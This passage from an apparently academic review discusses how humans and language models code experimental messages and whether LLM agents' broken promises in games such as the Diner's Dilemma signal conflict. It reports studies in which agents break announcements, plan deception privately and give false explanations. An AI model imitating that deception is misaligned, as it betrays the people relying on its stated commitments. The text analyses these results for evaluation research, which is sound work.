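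Houser and Xiao compared their game with two older methods. One is self-classification, in which researchers code their own data, as Charness and Dufwenberg did with their trust game messages. These researchers know the experiment well, but their hopes for the results could influence their coding. The other is standard content analysis, in which assistants follow a codebook. The assistants are more independent, but their pay usually doesn't depend on how carefully they read. Houser and Xiao argue that their game has advantages over both methods, and that this may be because it rewards coders. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) cites evidence that coders paid this way respond more to small changes in their instructions.

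The drawback is that the game pays people to predict one another's answers. A coder who thinks "I'll try my best" is a promise, but expects most others to call it empty talk, does better to answer "empty talk". If many coders reason this way, the group can settle on a simple reading that most of its members think is wrong.

It is also unclear whose convention matters when AI agents write to each other. A panel of human readers can reasonably stand in for a human receiver, but a language model may treat "I will aim for joint work" as a firm commitment or ignore it, whatever human readers think. An evaluator who wants to know what the receiving model had reason to expect might therefore need to test how that model responds to such wording.

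### Language models as coders

Economists were automating message coding before large language models were available. Penczynski trained a program on word counts from messages that people had already coded for how many steps ahead the writer was thinking. On 176 messages from two games, the better of two versions matched the human code 60% of the time. How often a message used the word "think" accounted for about 48% of the variation in the codes. A method like this needs many hand-coded examples for each new codebook, whereas a language model can start from the written instructions.

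Baranski and colleagues tested whether language models can replace research assistants. Three assistants recoded each of three sets: 91 messages from the trust game, 361 from the manager experiment and 750 conversations from the three-person bargaining game. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, all well behind the best models of 2026, each coded the same material five times from the same instructions. The researchers took each model's most frequent answer, then the majority answer among the three models. The models took 7.5 hours and cost $185, while the assistants worked 67 hours over five weeks and cost more than $1,000.

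Assistants often disagree among themselves, so the researchers didn't treat their codes as the truth. They set two conditions for calling the models reliable. The models had to agree with the assistants about as well as the independent human codes from the original studies did. The statistical analyses in those studies also had to lead to the same conclusions with the models' codes as with the assistants'.

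The models met both conditions. Averaged over 16 categories, kappa was 0.750 between the models and the assistants and 0.682 between the assistants and the original coders, a difference that could be due to chance. The original coders had worked from different instructions, which may have reduced their agreement with the assistants and made it easier for the models to match. Baranski and colleagues therefore also compared individual coders who had received the same instructions. Average kappa was 0.681 between an assistant and a model, and 0.668 between two assistants.

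When 12 statistical tests from the original studies were rerun, all 12 effects had the same sign with the models' codes as with the assistants', and 10 matched on whether the effect was significant at the 10% level. The assistants' codes reproduced the significance of the original results in only 9 of the 12 tests. In the trust game, promises were still associated with more cooperation.

The averages conceal some poor results.

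| Category | Share coded by models | Share coded by assistants | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise (trust game) | 56.0% | 60.4% | 0.865 |
| Competition between voters (bargaining) | 3.8% | 2.7% | 0.780 |
| Deal that leaves one person out (bargaining) | 20.5% | 40.0% | 0.462 |
| Social chat (manager experiment) | 45.4% | 19.4% | 0.401 |

The deals that leave one person out matter most because they are central to the bargaining study. The models found only half as many of these deals as the assistants did. They often misread shorthand such as "50-50 me you?", which proposes an even split that gives the third person nothing.

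Baranski and colleagues tried three ways to improve the prompt. Adding examples on which all the assistants had agreed lowered kappa for these deals slightly, to 0.420. Asking each model to rewrite the instructions in its own words raised it to only 0.489. Explaining the shorthand raised it to 0.758, and the share of conversations that the models coded as such deals rose to 43.1%. With similar guidance for the manager experiment, the models' codes also reproduced the two results that they had narrowly missed before. The gain might be smaller on new conversations, because the researchers found the shorthand by reading the conversations on which models and assistants disagreed, and then measured the improvement on the same dataset.

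Finding the problem required some human coding, but a small sample would almost certainly have been enough. When Baranski and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 10% of the bargaining data, kappa for these deals fell below 0.6 in 97% of the samples. Hand-coding a small sample also seems advisable for AI agents' messages, because agents that exchange many messages may develop their own abbreviations.

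Combining several models raised agreement with the assistants only slightly, from an average kappa of 0.726 for a single run of one model to 0.750 for all fifteen runs together. Kappa was 0.959 between two runs of the same model and 0.821 between runs of different models, both far above the 0.668 between two assistants. The models evidently share many of their readings, including mistaken ones, and a majority vote can't remove a mistake that most of the runs make. The same researchers stress in the documentation for *LLM Coding*, NYU Abu Dhabi's online tool based on this method, that repeated runs cannot eliminate a model's own biases.

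Across all categories, the models and the assistants disagreed on 730 of 8,998 codes. They disagreed on 2.0% of the codes for which the assistants were unanimous and the models were too, and on 35.1% of the rest. Baranski and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect ambiguous messages, which is probably right. But in about a fifth of the 730, all three assistants gave one code and all three models gave the opposite one. Ambiguity explains those cases less convincingly, so an evaluator should read them first.

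Çelebi and Penczynski prompted newer models, including GPT 5.4, with codebooks written for people. The models matched the human codes on 82–88% of items across three tasks, one on promises and two on strategic reasoning. For promises, the choice of model mattered more than how much of the codebook the prompt contained. Changes in format and wording had no consistent effect on accuracy, and letting the models reason before answering did not reliably help. The agreement percentages are not corrected for chance. They also cover only items on which two human coders had agreed, so accuracy on all messages, including the ambiguous ones, would probably be lower.

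### When a model imitates its coders

A model could agree well with human coders and still be poor at identifying what messages contain. Baranski and colleagues show how with a simulation of 225 messages, each with an even chance of containing some feature, such as a promise. Two assistants each code a message correctly with probability 0.9, and their errors are independent. A model predicts assistant 1's code rather than what the message contains, and it matches that code with probability 0.82.

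The two assistants give the same code when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The model therefore agrees with assistant 1 exactly as often as assistant 2 does, and kappa is 0.64 for either pair. Judged by agreement, the model is as good as another person. But it gives the correct code only when it copies a correct code or miscopies a wrong one, which has a probability of

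0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

These errors make any relationship between messages and behaviour look weaker. In the simulation, the receiver takes some action after 25% of real promises and 10% of other messages, a difference of 15 percentage points. A tenth of the messages that assistant 1 codes as promises are not promises, so receivers act after only 23.5% of them, and after 11.5% of the messages it codes as something else. The difference falls to 12 points with the assistant's codes and to about 7.7 points with the model's.

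Baranski and colleagues ran the simulation 2,500 times. The median estimate of the difference was 0.148 with the true codes, 0.118 with the assistant's and 0.076 with the model's. In 49% of the runs, the model's codes matched assistant 1's at least as well as assistant 2's did, and the model applied the code at a similar rate. In 36% of those runs, the assistant's and the model's codes still led to different conclusions about statistical significance, nearly always because the relationship was significant with the assistant's codes but not with the model's.

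The simulation assumes the extreme case of pure imitation. A model that judged each message itself and made errors at the same rate as the assistants would produce equally useful codes. Real models are probably somewhere in between, since their training rewards them for reproducing what people write and prompts often tell them to act as a research assistant. Agreement statistics alone cannot show how much a model imitates, so Baranski and colleagues were right to check the studies' conclusions as well. For false statements, though not for promises, an evaluator can do better by comparing the codes with a log of the facts.

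### Coding why AI agents failed

Studies of AI agents often ask coders to say what went wrong, which is harder than spotting a promise. Cemri and colleagues' Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists fourteen types of failure. They developed it over repeated rounds of coding by human experts, whose agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. That is very high, but coders who help refine the definitions will come to apply them alike, so a newcomer with only the written codebook might agree with them less.

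An automated judge agreed fairly closely with the experts. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original validation, a language model matched the experts' codes with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. A gap between accuracy and kappa is expected when most failure types are absent from most transcripts, because two coders can then agree often by marking failure types as absent.

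Sowietzki and colleagues used MAST on systems in which a cheaper model does the work and can ask a stronger one for advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro coded more than 1,600 failed runs, and the researchers checked 40 by hand. They chose the same main failure type as Gemini in 35 (87.5%). The two agreed on all ten runs in which the cheaper model worked alone, all ten in which it received advice at every opportunity, eight of ten in which the stronger model worked alone, and seven of ten in which a trained controller decided when to ask for advice. With ten runs per system, these differences could easily be due to chance. If they were real, Gemini would be least accurate on the system with the trained controller, which was the focus of the study, and a comparison of how the systems failed could be misleading.

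The researchers also checked by hand whether the advisor's advice had reached the working model. One MAST type is ignoring input from another agent, but an agent that never received the input would produce much the same final result. In every run where the advisor's last piece of advice warned that the work was off track, the working model received the warning and then declared the task finished without correcting anything. This rules out a fault in the channel in those runs, but it doesn't show why the model failed to act on the advice.

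Automated judges agree less about types of failure than about whether a system failed. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave three judge models the final response of a multi-agent system, the correct answer and the same list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether the response was broadly right. But in one case, when the system answered that it could not help because its tools lacked the necessary function, one judge coded the response as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. Neither label fits well, so the disagreement may come as much from the list as from the judges.

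The judges also missed failures that weren't visible in the text. A system could get stuck in an endless loop of reviews in which the correct answer kept appearing, and a judge that saw only the messages might count this as a success. Ma and colleagues got better results when the judge could see signals from the running system, such as stalls and incomplete outputs. An evaluator looking for competence failures probably needs those signals too, because an agent that runs out of time may have promised its work in good faith.

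Labels seem harder to apply the more they depend on following a conversation. When Pitre and colleagues asked models to label whole debates without further help, the models could sometimes identify broad categories, such as a faulty group decision, but struggled to tie an error to a particular turn or judge whether a later reply had repaired it. For their main results, the researchers instead used a more structured process, with summaries of each debate and marked passages as evidence.

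People also find such judgments difficult. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four expert coders judged whether agents had grounded their statements. An agent that stated a count without confirming it, for example, had not. The coders' agreement was only 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly judged which step caused a failure, its judgments varied in much the same way as human experts' judgments do. Low agreement between a model and one human coder is therefore weak evidence against the model, unless people agree with each other considerably better.

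None of these schemes separates conflict from miscoordination, so their kappas don't show how reliably coders can tell the two apart. But the disagreement over causes is another reason to have coders record only what the agents said.

### How coder errors weaken the evidence

Coder errors matter for the diagnosis because they reduce the difference between the two causes. Take the earlier hypothetical rates for broken promises, 60% under conflict and 30% under miscoordination. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a coder finds, and specificity is the share of other cases that the coder correctly leaves out. The rate at which the code appears in the data is then

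sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

If broken promises occur in 60% of conflict cases and 30% of miscoordination cases, and a coder correctly classifies 90% of cases with a broken promise and 90% of cases without one, the coder reports a broken promise in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the conflict cases and in 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the miscoordination cases. The likelihood ratio of such a report falls from 2 to about 1.7, so an evaluator who started with even odds should put the probability of conflict at 63% instead of 67%.

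That loss is modest, but it is much greater for rare codes. Suppose a certain kind of threat appears in 4% of conflict cases and 1% of miscoordination cases. The table shows the likelihood ratio for each code at different levels of coder accuracy. The last row uses the 75.6% from the simulation.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Broken promise (60% and 30%) | Threat (4% and 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
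| 90% | 99% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 75.6% | 75.6% | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With perfect coding, the threat is the stronger evidence of the two. With 90% accuracy, it is almost useless as evidence, because most reported threats are false alarms. For rare codes, specificity therefore matters most. If a codebook makes coders more reluctant to label a message a threat, they will miss some real threats, but the ones they report are more likely to be real.

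The same calculation shows why a low kappa for a rare code matters. Two coders with 90% sensitivity and specificity, whose errors are independent, would reach a kappa of 0.64 on a code that applies to half of cases, but only about 0.21 on one that applies to 4%. They agree on 82% of cases either way, but their errors make the rare code far less useful as evidence.

The correction is needed only if the 60% and 30% are the true rates. If they come from a study whose coders made the same errors as the evaluator's coders, the rates already include those errors, and correcting for them again would understate the evidence. The correction is needed when careful human coders supplied the rates and a language model codes the new transcripts.

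So far the errors have been equally common under both causes. If they are more common under one cause, they can make an uninformative code look informative. Suppose agents break promises in 30% of failures whatever the cause, so a broken promise carries no information about the cause. A coder who can see the payoffs detects 90% of the broken promises under either cause. But the coder is quicker to suspect bad faith when the agents' interests clash. Where no promise was broken, the coder wrongly reports one in 30% of conflict failures and 10% of miscoordination failures. In total, the coder reports broken promises in 48% of conflict failures and 34% of miscoordination failures, so the code appears to have a likelihood ratio of 1.4 when the true ratio is 1.

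### Correcting a model's codes with a hand-coded sample

Errors by language models can reverse a result as well as weaken it. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, used models to label texts in finance and political economy and then estimated how the labels related to other variables. The estimates differed in size, statistical significance and even sign depending on the model and the wording of the prompt, which researchers who tried only one model and one prompt could not have noticed.

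Ludwig and colleagues' remedy is to have people code a small random sample and use it to estimate the model's errors. They apply this to regressions, but the idea is easiest to see with a simple percentage. Suppose a model codes 2,000 failed interactions and flags a broken promise in 50% of them. A person then codes a random 200. In this sample, the model flags 104 interactions and the person flags 88, because the model flags 22 that the person doesn't and misses 6 that the person flags. The model's figure is therefore 8 percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting this from 50% gives a corrected estimate of 42% for all 2,000.

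The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the person's 44% from the 200 cases alone. It is more precise because the model's codes, though imperfect, add information about the 1,800 cases that nobody read. The more closely those codes match the human ones, the more precise the corrected estimate is.

To use such a correction for diagnosis, the evaluator needs a hand-coded sample for each cause, since the model may make more errors under one cause than another. The samples have to come from cases where the cause is known in some other way, for instance because the researchers set the payoffs. Even then, the correction only brings the model's estimate into line with the human coder's. In Baranski and colleagues' simulation, it would at best raise the estimate from 0.076 to the human coder's 0.118, when the true value was 0.15.

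Rare codes require a different sampling method. If threats occur in 3% of failures, a random sample of 200 failures will contain about six, too few to estimate how often the model misses them. An evaluator can sample more efficiently by hand-coding a larger share of the cases that the model flagged as threats and a smaller share of the rest. The evaluator then has to weight each hand-coded case by the number of cases it represents. Without this weighting, the estimate will overstate how common threats are, because the sample deliberately includes more of them.

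## Does a broken promise show conflict?

When an agent promises to cooperate and then doesn't, the obvious explanation is that it never wanted to. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The agent promised to do something.
2. It could have done it.
3. It did not do it.
4. So it preferred an outcome that the others did not want.

The conclusion can be false even if the three premises are true. In the stag hunt in table 1, B likes joint work best but breaks its promise because it doubts A. The premises are also often less certain than they look in a transcript.

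### Other reasons for breaking a promise

B breaks its promise because it fears that its partner will defect. An evaluator can recognise this fear by asking whether the agent would have kept its promise if it had been sure that its partner would cooperate. The agent would have kept it in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma of table 2. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because an agent that meant to cheat all along can also claim that it was afraid.

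The situation may also change between the promise and the action, if only because the agent has now heard what the others promised. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses 5 points unless somebody volunteers. If somebody does, the volunteers get nothing and the rest get 1 point each. Suppose agents A and B both promise to volunteer. One volunteer is enough, so B can back out and gain a point without anyone else losing any. But if A reasons the same way, everyone loses 5 points. A and B disagreed slightly about who should volunteer, but the loss came from each wrongly expecting the other to do it. A change in the situation doesn't rule out conflict, though. If B sincerely promises to help A but then backs out for a better offer, their aims still conflict.

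Some agents can't keep all their promises. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of LLM agents elected managers, and candidates could privately offer rewards for votes. The agents fulfilled only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace. Voters broke 39% of these deals and managers broke 33%. But each voter had only one vote, so a voter who had accepted two offers could honor only one. Before blaming the voters, an evaluator would want to know how many deals each voter had made and whether that voter had noticed that they clashed.

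The sender, receiver and coder may also understand a promise differently. Seyedin and colleagues used a classifier that turned vague statements into numbers, so a promise of a high contribution counted as about 17.5 of 20 tokens. They flagged any gap of more than 5 tokens or 25% between the promise and the contribution. Under this rule, an agent that promised a high contribution and gave 12 tokens broke its word, though it may well have considered 12 high.

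Breaking a promise can help everyone. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, give an example from a game in which three agents fish in the same lake. Each can take up to five fish, but if they take more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. One agent has promised to take two fish and the others four each. If all three keep their promises, they take ten and get nothing. If the first agent breaks its promise and takes only one, the total is nine and all three get the fish they took.

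### Promises between people

Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game is close to a clean test of the argument. Its design rules out fear, because the sender's choice counts only if the receiver has chosen In. A sender who breaks a promise to roll gains $4 and costs the receiver $10 on average. Every sender is able to roll, and nothing changes after the promise. Conflict is therefore the best explanation for the ten broken promises, except where senders misunderstood the game.

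Broken promises still revealed only a minority of the uncooperative senders. Of the 48 people who promised to roll, 38 did so (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise (33%). Of the 39 people who did not roll, 29 had never promised to, so an evaluator who looked only for broken promises would have missed about three-quarters of the people who put their own $4 first.

A kept promise doesn't show that interests were aligned either, since the 38 who rolled each gave up $4. Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, the wish not to let others down. Let *τ* be the sender's estimate of how likely the receiver thinks a roll is, and *γ* the sender's sensitivity to guilt. A receiver who expects a roll with probability *τ* expects $10*τ* on average, so a sender who does not roll earns 14 but suffers guilt of 10*γτ*. Rolling is better if

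14 − 10*γτ* < 10,

which means *γτ* must be above 0.4. Someone with *γ* = 0.7 will roll only if *τ* is above 57%. On average, senders who had promised put *τ* at 63% and the others put it at 55%, so for such a person the difference would be just enough to matter.

Later experiments suggest that expectations only partly explain why people keep promises. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, found that changed expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake. Ismayilov and Potters (2012), in *Promises as Commitments*, replaced half of the messages with an empty sheet. Even when the receiver never saw the message, senders who had written a promise were more trustworthy than those who had not. This may be partly because trustworthy people are more likely to promise. But selection can't explain why,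 in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment, letting people write to the receiver made more of them roll (57%, up from 34%).

The fear of being watched doesn't seem to explain it either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind version of the experiment, with results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

If people dislike breaking promises, a person who breaks one probably had a fairly strong reason. The same dislike affects what people say beforehand. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) studied a television game show in which contestants played a high-stakes variant of the prisoner's dilemma. They suspected that contestants who planned to defect would avoid outright lies and prefer statements they could later interpret as true. They therefore sorted each statement by whether it was explicit and whether it was unconditional,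 instead of just asking whether it was a promise. The examples below are invented.

| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "I will work jointly." | "I will work jointly if you do." |
| Implicit | "Joint work is the right thing to do." | "If we both work jointly, we both win." |

Contestants whose statements were conditional or implicit were less likely to cooperate. A count of broken promises can miss these contestants, because a statement like "Joint work is the right thing to do" would not count as a promise under a strict codebook. The people most likely to defect would then have the fewest promises to break. Evasive wording can therefore be a sign of conflict in people, but in LLM agents it may only reflect how the model usually writes.

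### Promises that the models did not make

An LLM agent may not treat an announcement as binding. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine models, in groups of three to five agents, on six games, including the fishing game, the volunteer's dilemma, one about splitting a restaurant bill and one about contributing to a shared pool. They told each model that it had publicly announced an action, described the other agents' announcements and asked what it would actually do. They also told it to maximise its payout. On average, the models deviated from 56.6% of the announcements, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

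The researchers assigned these announcements instead of letting the models choose them, so that every model would face the same decisions. They covered every possible combination, including those that would end in disaster if every model kept its word. They argue that a model that deviates from an assigned commitment would probably deviate from its own too. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a model that writes its own announcement can announce what it intends to do.

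Many of the rates are what we would expect from a model that ignored its announcements. In the restaurant game, a player always earns more by ordering the expensive dish. A model that always orders it will deviate in the half of cases where it is told that it announced the cheap dish. GPT-5 deviated in 50% of cases at every group size. In the shared-pool game, a player can contribute zero to five tokens and earns most by contributing none. A model that never contributes will deviate from five of the six possible announcements, or 83%, which is also GPT-5's rate. These rates show which actions GPT-5 preferred, but they are almost no evidence of how it treats promises. Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in the shared-pool game, even though it would usually have earned more by breaking them.

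Shi and colleagues also sorted the deviations by their effect on the agent and on the group, assuming the other agents did what they had announced. The third column shows how often models deviated in each way when the game allowed it. The last column, calculated from the results for each model and game, shows the share of all cases.

| Type of deviation | Effect on the agent and the group | Rate when possible | Share of all cases |
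|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Agent gains, group is no worse off | 72.9% | 29% |
| Selfish | Agent gains, group loses | 38.4% | 16% |
| Altruistic | Agent does not gain, group does | 27.7% | 3% |
| Sabotaging | Neither gains | 19.3% | 9% |

Only the selfish deviations clearly fit the argument that broken promises show conflict, and they make up little more than a quarter of the total (16 of 57 percentage points). The name of the largest group, "win-win", overstates the benefit, since the other agents need not gain anything. An agent that announces one fish and takes five belongs in this group as long as the lake survives. Such a deviation is hardly a sign of conflict, because nobody loses by it.

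The sorting can't detect fear, because it assumes that the others keep their word. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had supposedly announced a catch of two fish and the others a combined catch of seven. If all had kept to this, they would have taken nine and the lake would have survived. Claude took none, and explained that it could not trust the others to stop at seven. The scheme counts this as sabotage, because Claude earned less and the group was no better off. Claude's explanation suggests that it acted out of fear and made a mistake, since an agent that takes no fish earns nothing whether or not the lake survives.

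### Did the models know they were breaking a promise?

Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate 20,428 of the explanations that models gave for deviating. The scale for awareness runs from 1 to 5:

| Score | What the explanation contains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 50% |
| 2 | A mention of it, but no acknowledgement of deviating | 4% |
| 3 | An acknowledgement in neutral words, such as "reconsidering" | 30% |
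| 4 | Words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 5% |
| 5 | Reasoning about secrecy, game theory or whether others will deviate | 12% |

So in 54% of the explanations, the model did not acknowledge that it was departing from what it had announced. Only four of the nine models scored 1 or 2 in more than half of their explanations, although Shi and colleagues conclude that most models fail to acknowledge the departure. Two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, account for 43% of these low scores. Qwen3-235B scored that low in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 29%. The prompt asked for "brief reasoning", so some models may have considered the announcement and left it out.

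A high score is not good evidence of bad faith either. The explanation in which Claude took no fish because it distrusted the others received a 5. So did one in which Claude wrote that it had announced zero fish to encourage the others to catch more. That can't have been its reason, because the researchers chose the announcement.

Some of the data may also be wrong. In one example, Qwen3-30B gave a long argument for keeping its promise to take no fish, but the recorded action was to take five. The researchers ran each case five times and recorded the most common action, so the explanation may come from a run with a different action. Qwen3-30B took the same action in all five runs in only 22% of cases.

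An agent can be in conflict with the others without being aware that it is breaking a promise. If it orders the expensive dish without thinking of its announcement, it may be acting in good faith, but it is still pursuing its own payoff at the others' expense. The broken promise then adds little to the evidence from the order itself.

### Plans, announcements and actions

In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues let models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents, running on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, the agents made public announcements in turn, and then each agent chose an action. Across all repetitions, the study collected about 126,000 agent-rounds, each recording one agent's plan, announcement and action in one round.

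The three stages distinguish two kinds of commitment break. Suppose an agent announces "cheap" and then orders the expensive dish. If it had privately planned to order the cheap dish, it changed its mind after the announcement, and Shi and colleagues call the break impulsive. If it had planned to say "cheap" and order "expensive", the break is stated premeditation, meaning that the agent had already stated in its private plan that it would break the commitment.

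Where breaks were most common, over 90% of them were premeditated in this sense. But the same model could behave very differently in different games. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in the restaurant game, nearly all with stated premeditation. In the volunteer's dilemma, it broke 29%, and only 4.5% of those breaks were premeditated. It usually changed its plan after seeing the other announcements, as one would expect when another agent offers to volunteer.

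Stated premeditation rules out a last-minute change of mind. It does not rule out fear, since an agent that distrusts its partners can plan from the start to protect itself. The high rates may also owe something to the procedure. Before an agent announced anything, and again before it acted, the prompt repeated its private plan to it. A model that has just reread its intention to say "cheap" and order "expensive" may carry it out simply to be consistent. The planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. Repeating the experiment without showing the plan again would reveal how much this mattered. (Whether the plans reflect the models' real reasons is a further question.)

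### The same broken announcements, opposite outcomes

In the restaurant game, known as the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8. The cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. If everyone orders cheap, each diner's payoff is 5 − 2 = 3. If everyone orders expensive, it is 10 − 8 = 2.

A diner who switches from the cheap dish to the expensive one adds 6 to the bill but pays only 1.2 of it. The expensive dish is worth 5 more to that diner, for a net gain of 3.8. The other four pay 1.2 more each, or 4.8 in total. So each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others do, but the group loses 1 every time somebody switches.

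GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick looked almost identical when they played this game in groups of their own kind.

| | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements broken | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Stated premeditation, share of agent-rounds | 96.6% | 98.2% |
| Usual announcement | "Cheap" | "Expensive" |
| Usual order | Expensive | Cheap |
| Mean payoff | 2.00 | 2.99 |

The GPT-5.2 agents promised restraint and then ordered the expensive dish, and the group always ended at the worse outcome. The Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish, but ordered the cheap one and did almost as well as the game allows. Both groups broke their commitments at nearly the same rate, giving a likelihood ratio of 0.967/0.984, or about 1, so the rate of commitment breaks would not help an evaluator tell the failing group from the successful one.

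A better definition of a promise solves much of this problem. By the rule proposed earlier, "I will order the expensive dish" isn't a promise, because the other diners wouldn't welcome it. A coder who applied that rule would find broken promises throughout the GPT-5.2 groups and hardly any in the Llama groups. It is unclear why the Llama agents announced the opposite of what they did, but it didn't help their reputations. When agents rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, the Llama agents gave an average of 1.07, even lower than the 1.17 in the GPT-5.2 groups. The agents seem to have judged each other by whether announcements were accurate, not by whether anyone was harmed.

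### When models read announcements differently

The Llama agents did much worse in mixed groups. One Llama agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Everyone pays the same share of the bill, so a diner who orders the expensive dish always earns 5 more than one who orders the cheap dish in the same round. These figures imply that the GPT and Claude agents ordered the expensive dish in practically every round, while the Llama agent ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude.

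Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in how the models interpret announcements. On their account, Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, so when the others announce "cheap" it orders the cheap dish too. GPT and Claude treat announcements as non-binding and order whatever gives them the highest payoff. The Llama agent did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the others (0.23 with GPT and −0.10 with Claude). This fits the idea that the extra announcements misled it further.

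Other results fit this explanation less well. In all-Llama groups, nearly all the agents announced "expensive" and nearly all ordered the cheap dish, which is odd for a model that takes announcements at face value. Llama may simply be more inclined to order the cheap dish. But when two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the gap reversed. The Llama agents earned 4.38 and the GPT agents 1.53, which implies that the GPT agents ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time. A fixed difference in how the models read announcements can't explain this reversal.

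The study's compliance measure doesn't settle this question, because it records only whether one agent's action matches another's announcement. With one Llama agent among four Claude agents, the Claude agents' orders matched the Llama agent's announcements 80% of the time, while the Llama agent's orders matched the Claude agents' announcements only 55% of the time. By this measure Claude was the more compliant model, probably because the Llama agent often announced "expensive" and the Claude agents were ordering the expensive dish anyway.

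If the models do read announcements differently, whether the failure also involves conflict depends on the game. In the Diner's Dilemma, the misunderstanding would affect who pays, but the aims conflict anyway because the GPT agents gain at the Llama agent's expense. In a stag hunt, the same misunderstanding could cause a failure without any conflict. One agent would rely on a promise that the other had meant as a vague statement of intent, and both would lose. Shi and colleagues found much smaller gaps in a coordination game in which everyone's pay depended on the lowest effort in the group.

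### Conflict without broken promises

An agent whose aims conflict with the others' can also be open about it. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke every announcement in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Their payoff was 2.00 throughout, so they kept ordering the expensive dish but became more honest about it. In some groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents, about 90% of announcements were false in the first round and none were by the fourth. Trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, though the agents were no better off.

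This did not happen in every mixture. In groups of one Claude agent and four GPT agents, the GPT agents broke 66% of their announcements over the ten rounds. In groups of one GPT agent and four Claude agents, the Claude agents broke only 10%. Every agent earned about 2.00 in both cases, so a count of broken promises would have made the same conflict look several times worse in the groups with a GPT majority.

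Agents may break fewer promises because they are cooperating more or because they have given up on cooperating. Both happened in the shared-pool game, where an agent earns 5.00 if nobody contributes and 7.50 if everybody contributes everything.

| | Announcements broken, first and last round | Mean payoff, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% to 5% | 5.12 to 5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% to 8% | 5.00 to 6.07 |

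The GPT agents became honest by admitting that they would contribute nothing. The Claude agents instead started to contribute, and by the last round they were giving an average of about two of their five tokens. Someone who looked only at broken announcements would have thought both groups had solved the same problem.

Seyedin and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their contribution game. Each of five agents received 20 tokens per round, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among the agents, so an agent got back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributed. They write that Grok 3 "defects honestly", because it contributed in only 16% of its turns but had a deception rate of 0.9%. Qwen Plus contributed nothing at first, and when it could send messages, it made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them.

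However, the two figures for Grok come from different conditions. When agents could not communicate, Grok contributed 16% of the time, but it had no promises to break. When agents could send public messages, Grok contributed in 95% of its turns. So it seems to have cooperated when it could talk, rather than openly announcing that it would defect. The conclusion about Qwen is better supported, because Qwen both lied and withheld contributions in the same conditions.

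The study's figures are also unstable. Seyedin and colleagues ran the condition without a manager or messages twice, and DeepSeek V3 contributed in 64% of its turns in one set of runs and 97% in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 96% to 55.5%. With only a few runs per condition and no estimates of variation, small differences between models mean little. The study also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, so an agent could promise 20 tokens, give 10 and be classed as a cooperator that had broken its promise.

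### When a broken promise is strong evidence

Ruling out other explanations can make a broken promise much stronger evidence of conflict. In the earlier hypothetical, 60% of conflict failures and 30% of miscoordination failures contain a broken promise. Suppose fear explains the broken promise in 20 of every 100 miscoordination failures. If the evaluator can set those cases aside, 80 remain, and 10 of them (12.5%) contain a broken promise. The likelihood ratio then rises from 2 to 4.8, assuming the rate under conflict stays at 60%. An evaluator who started with even odds would put the probability of conflict at 83% instead of 67%.

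An evaluator can rule out fear most easily by looking at agents that acted after seeing their partner cooperate. The trust game does this by design. To rule out inability, the evaluator can check the logs to see whether the agent had the time, tools and permissions it needed, or had done the same task before. The promise should be explicit and unconditional, and written by the agent rather than supplied by an experimenter. If the agent learned something important after making the promise, the evaluator has to ask whether a cooperative agent would also have changed its mind on learning it.

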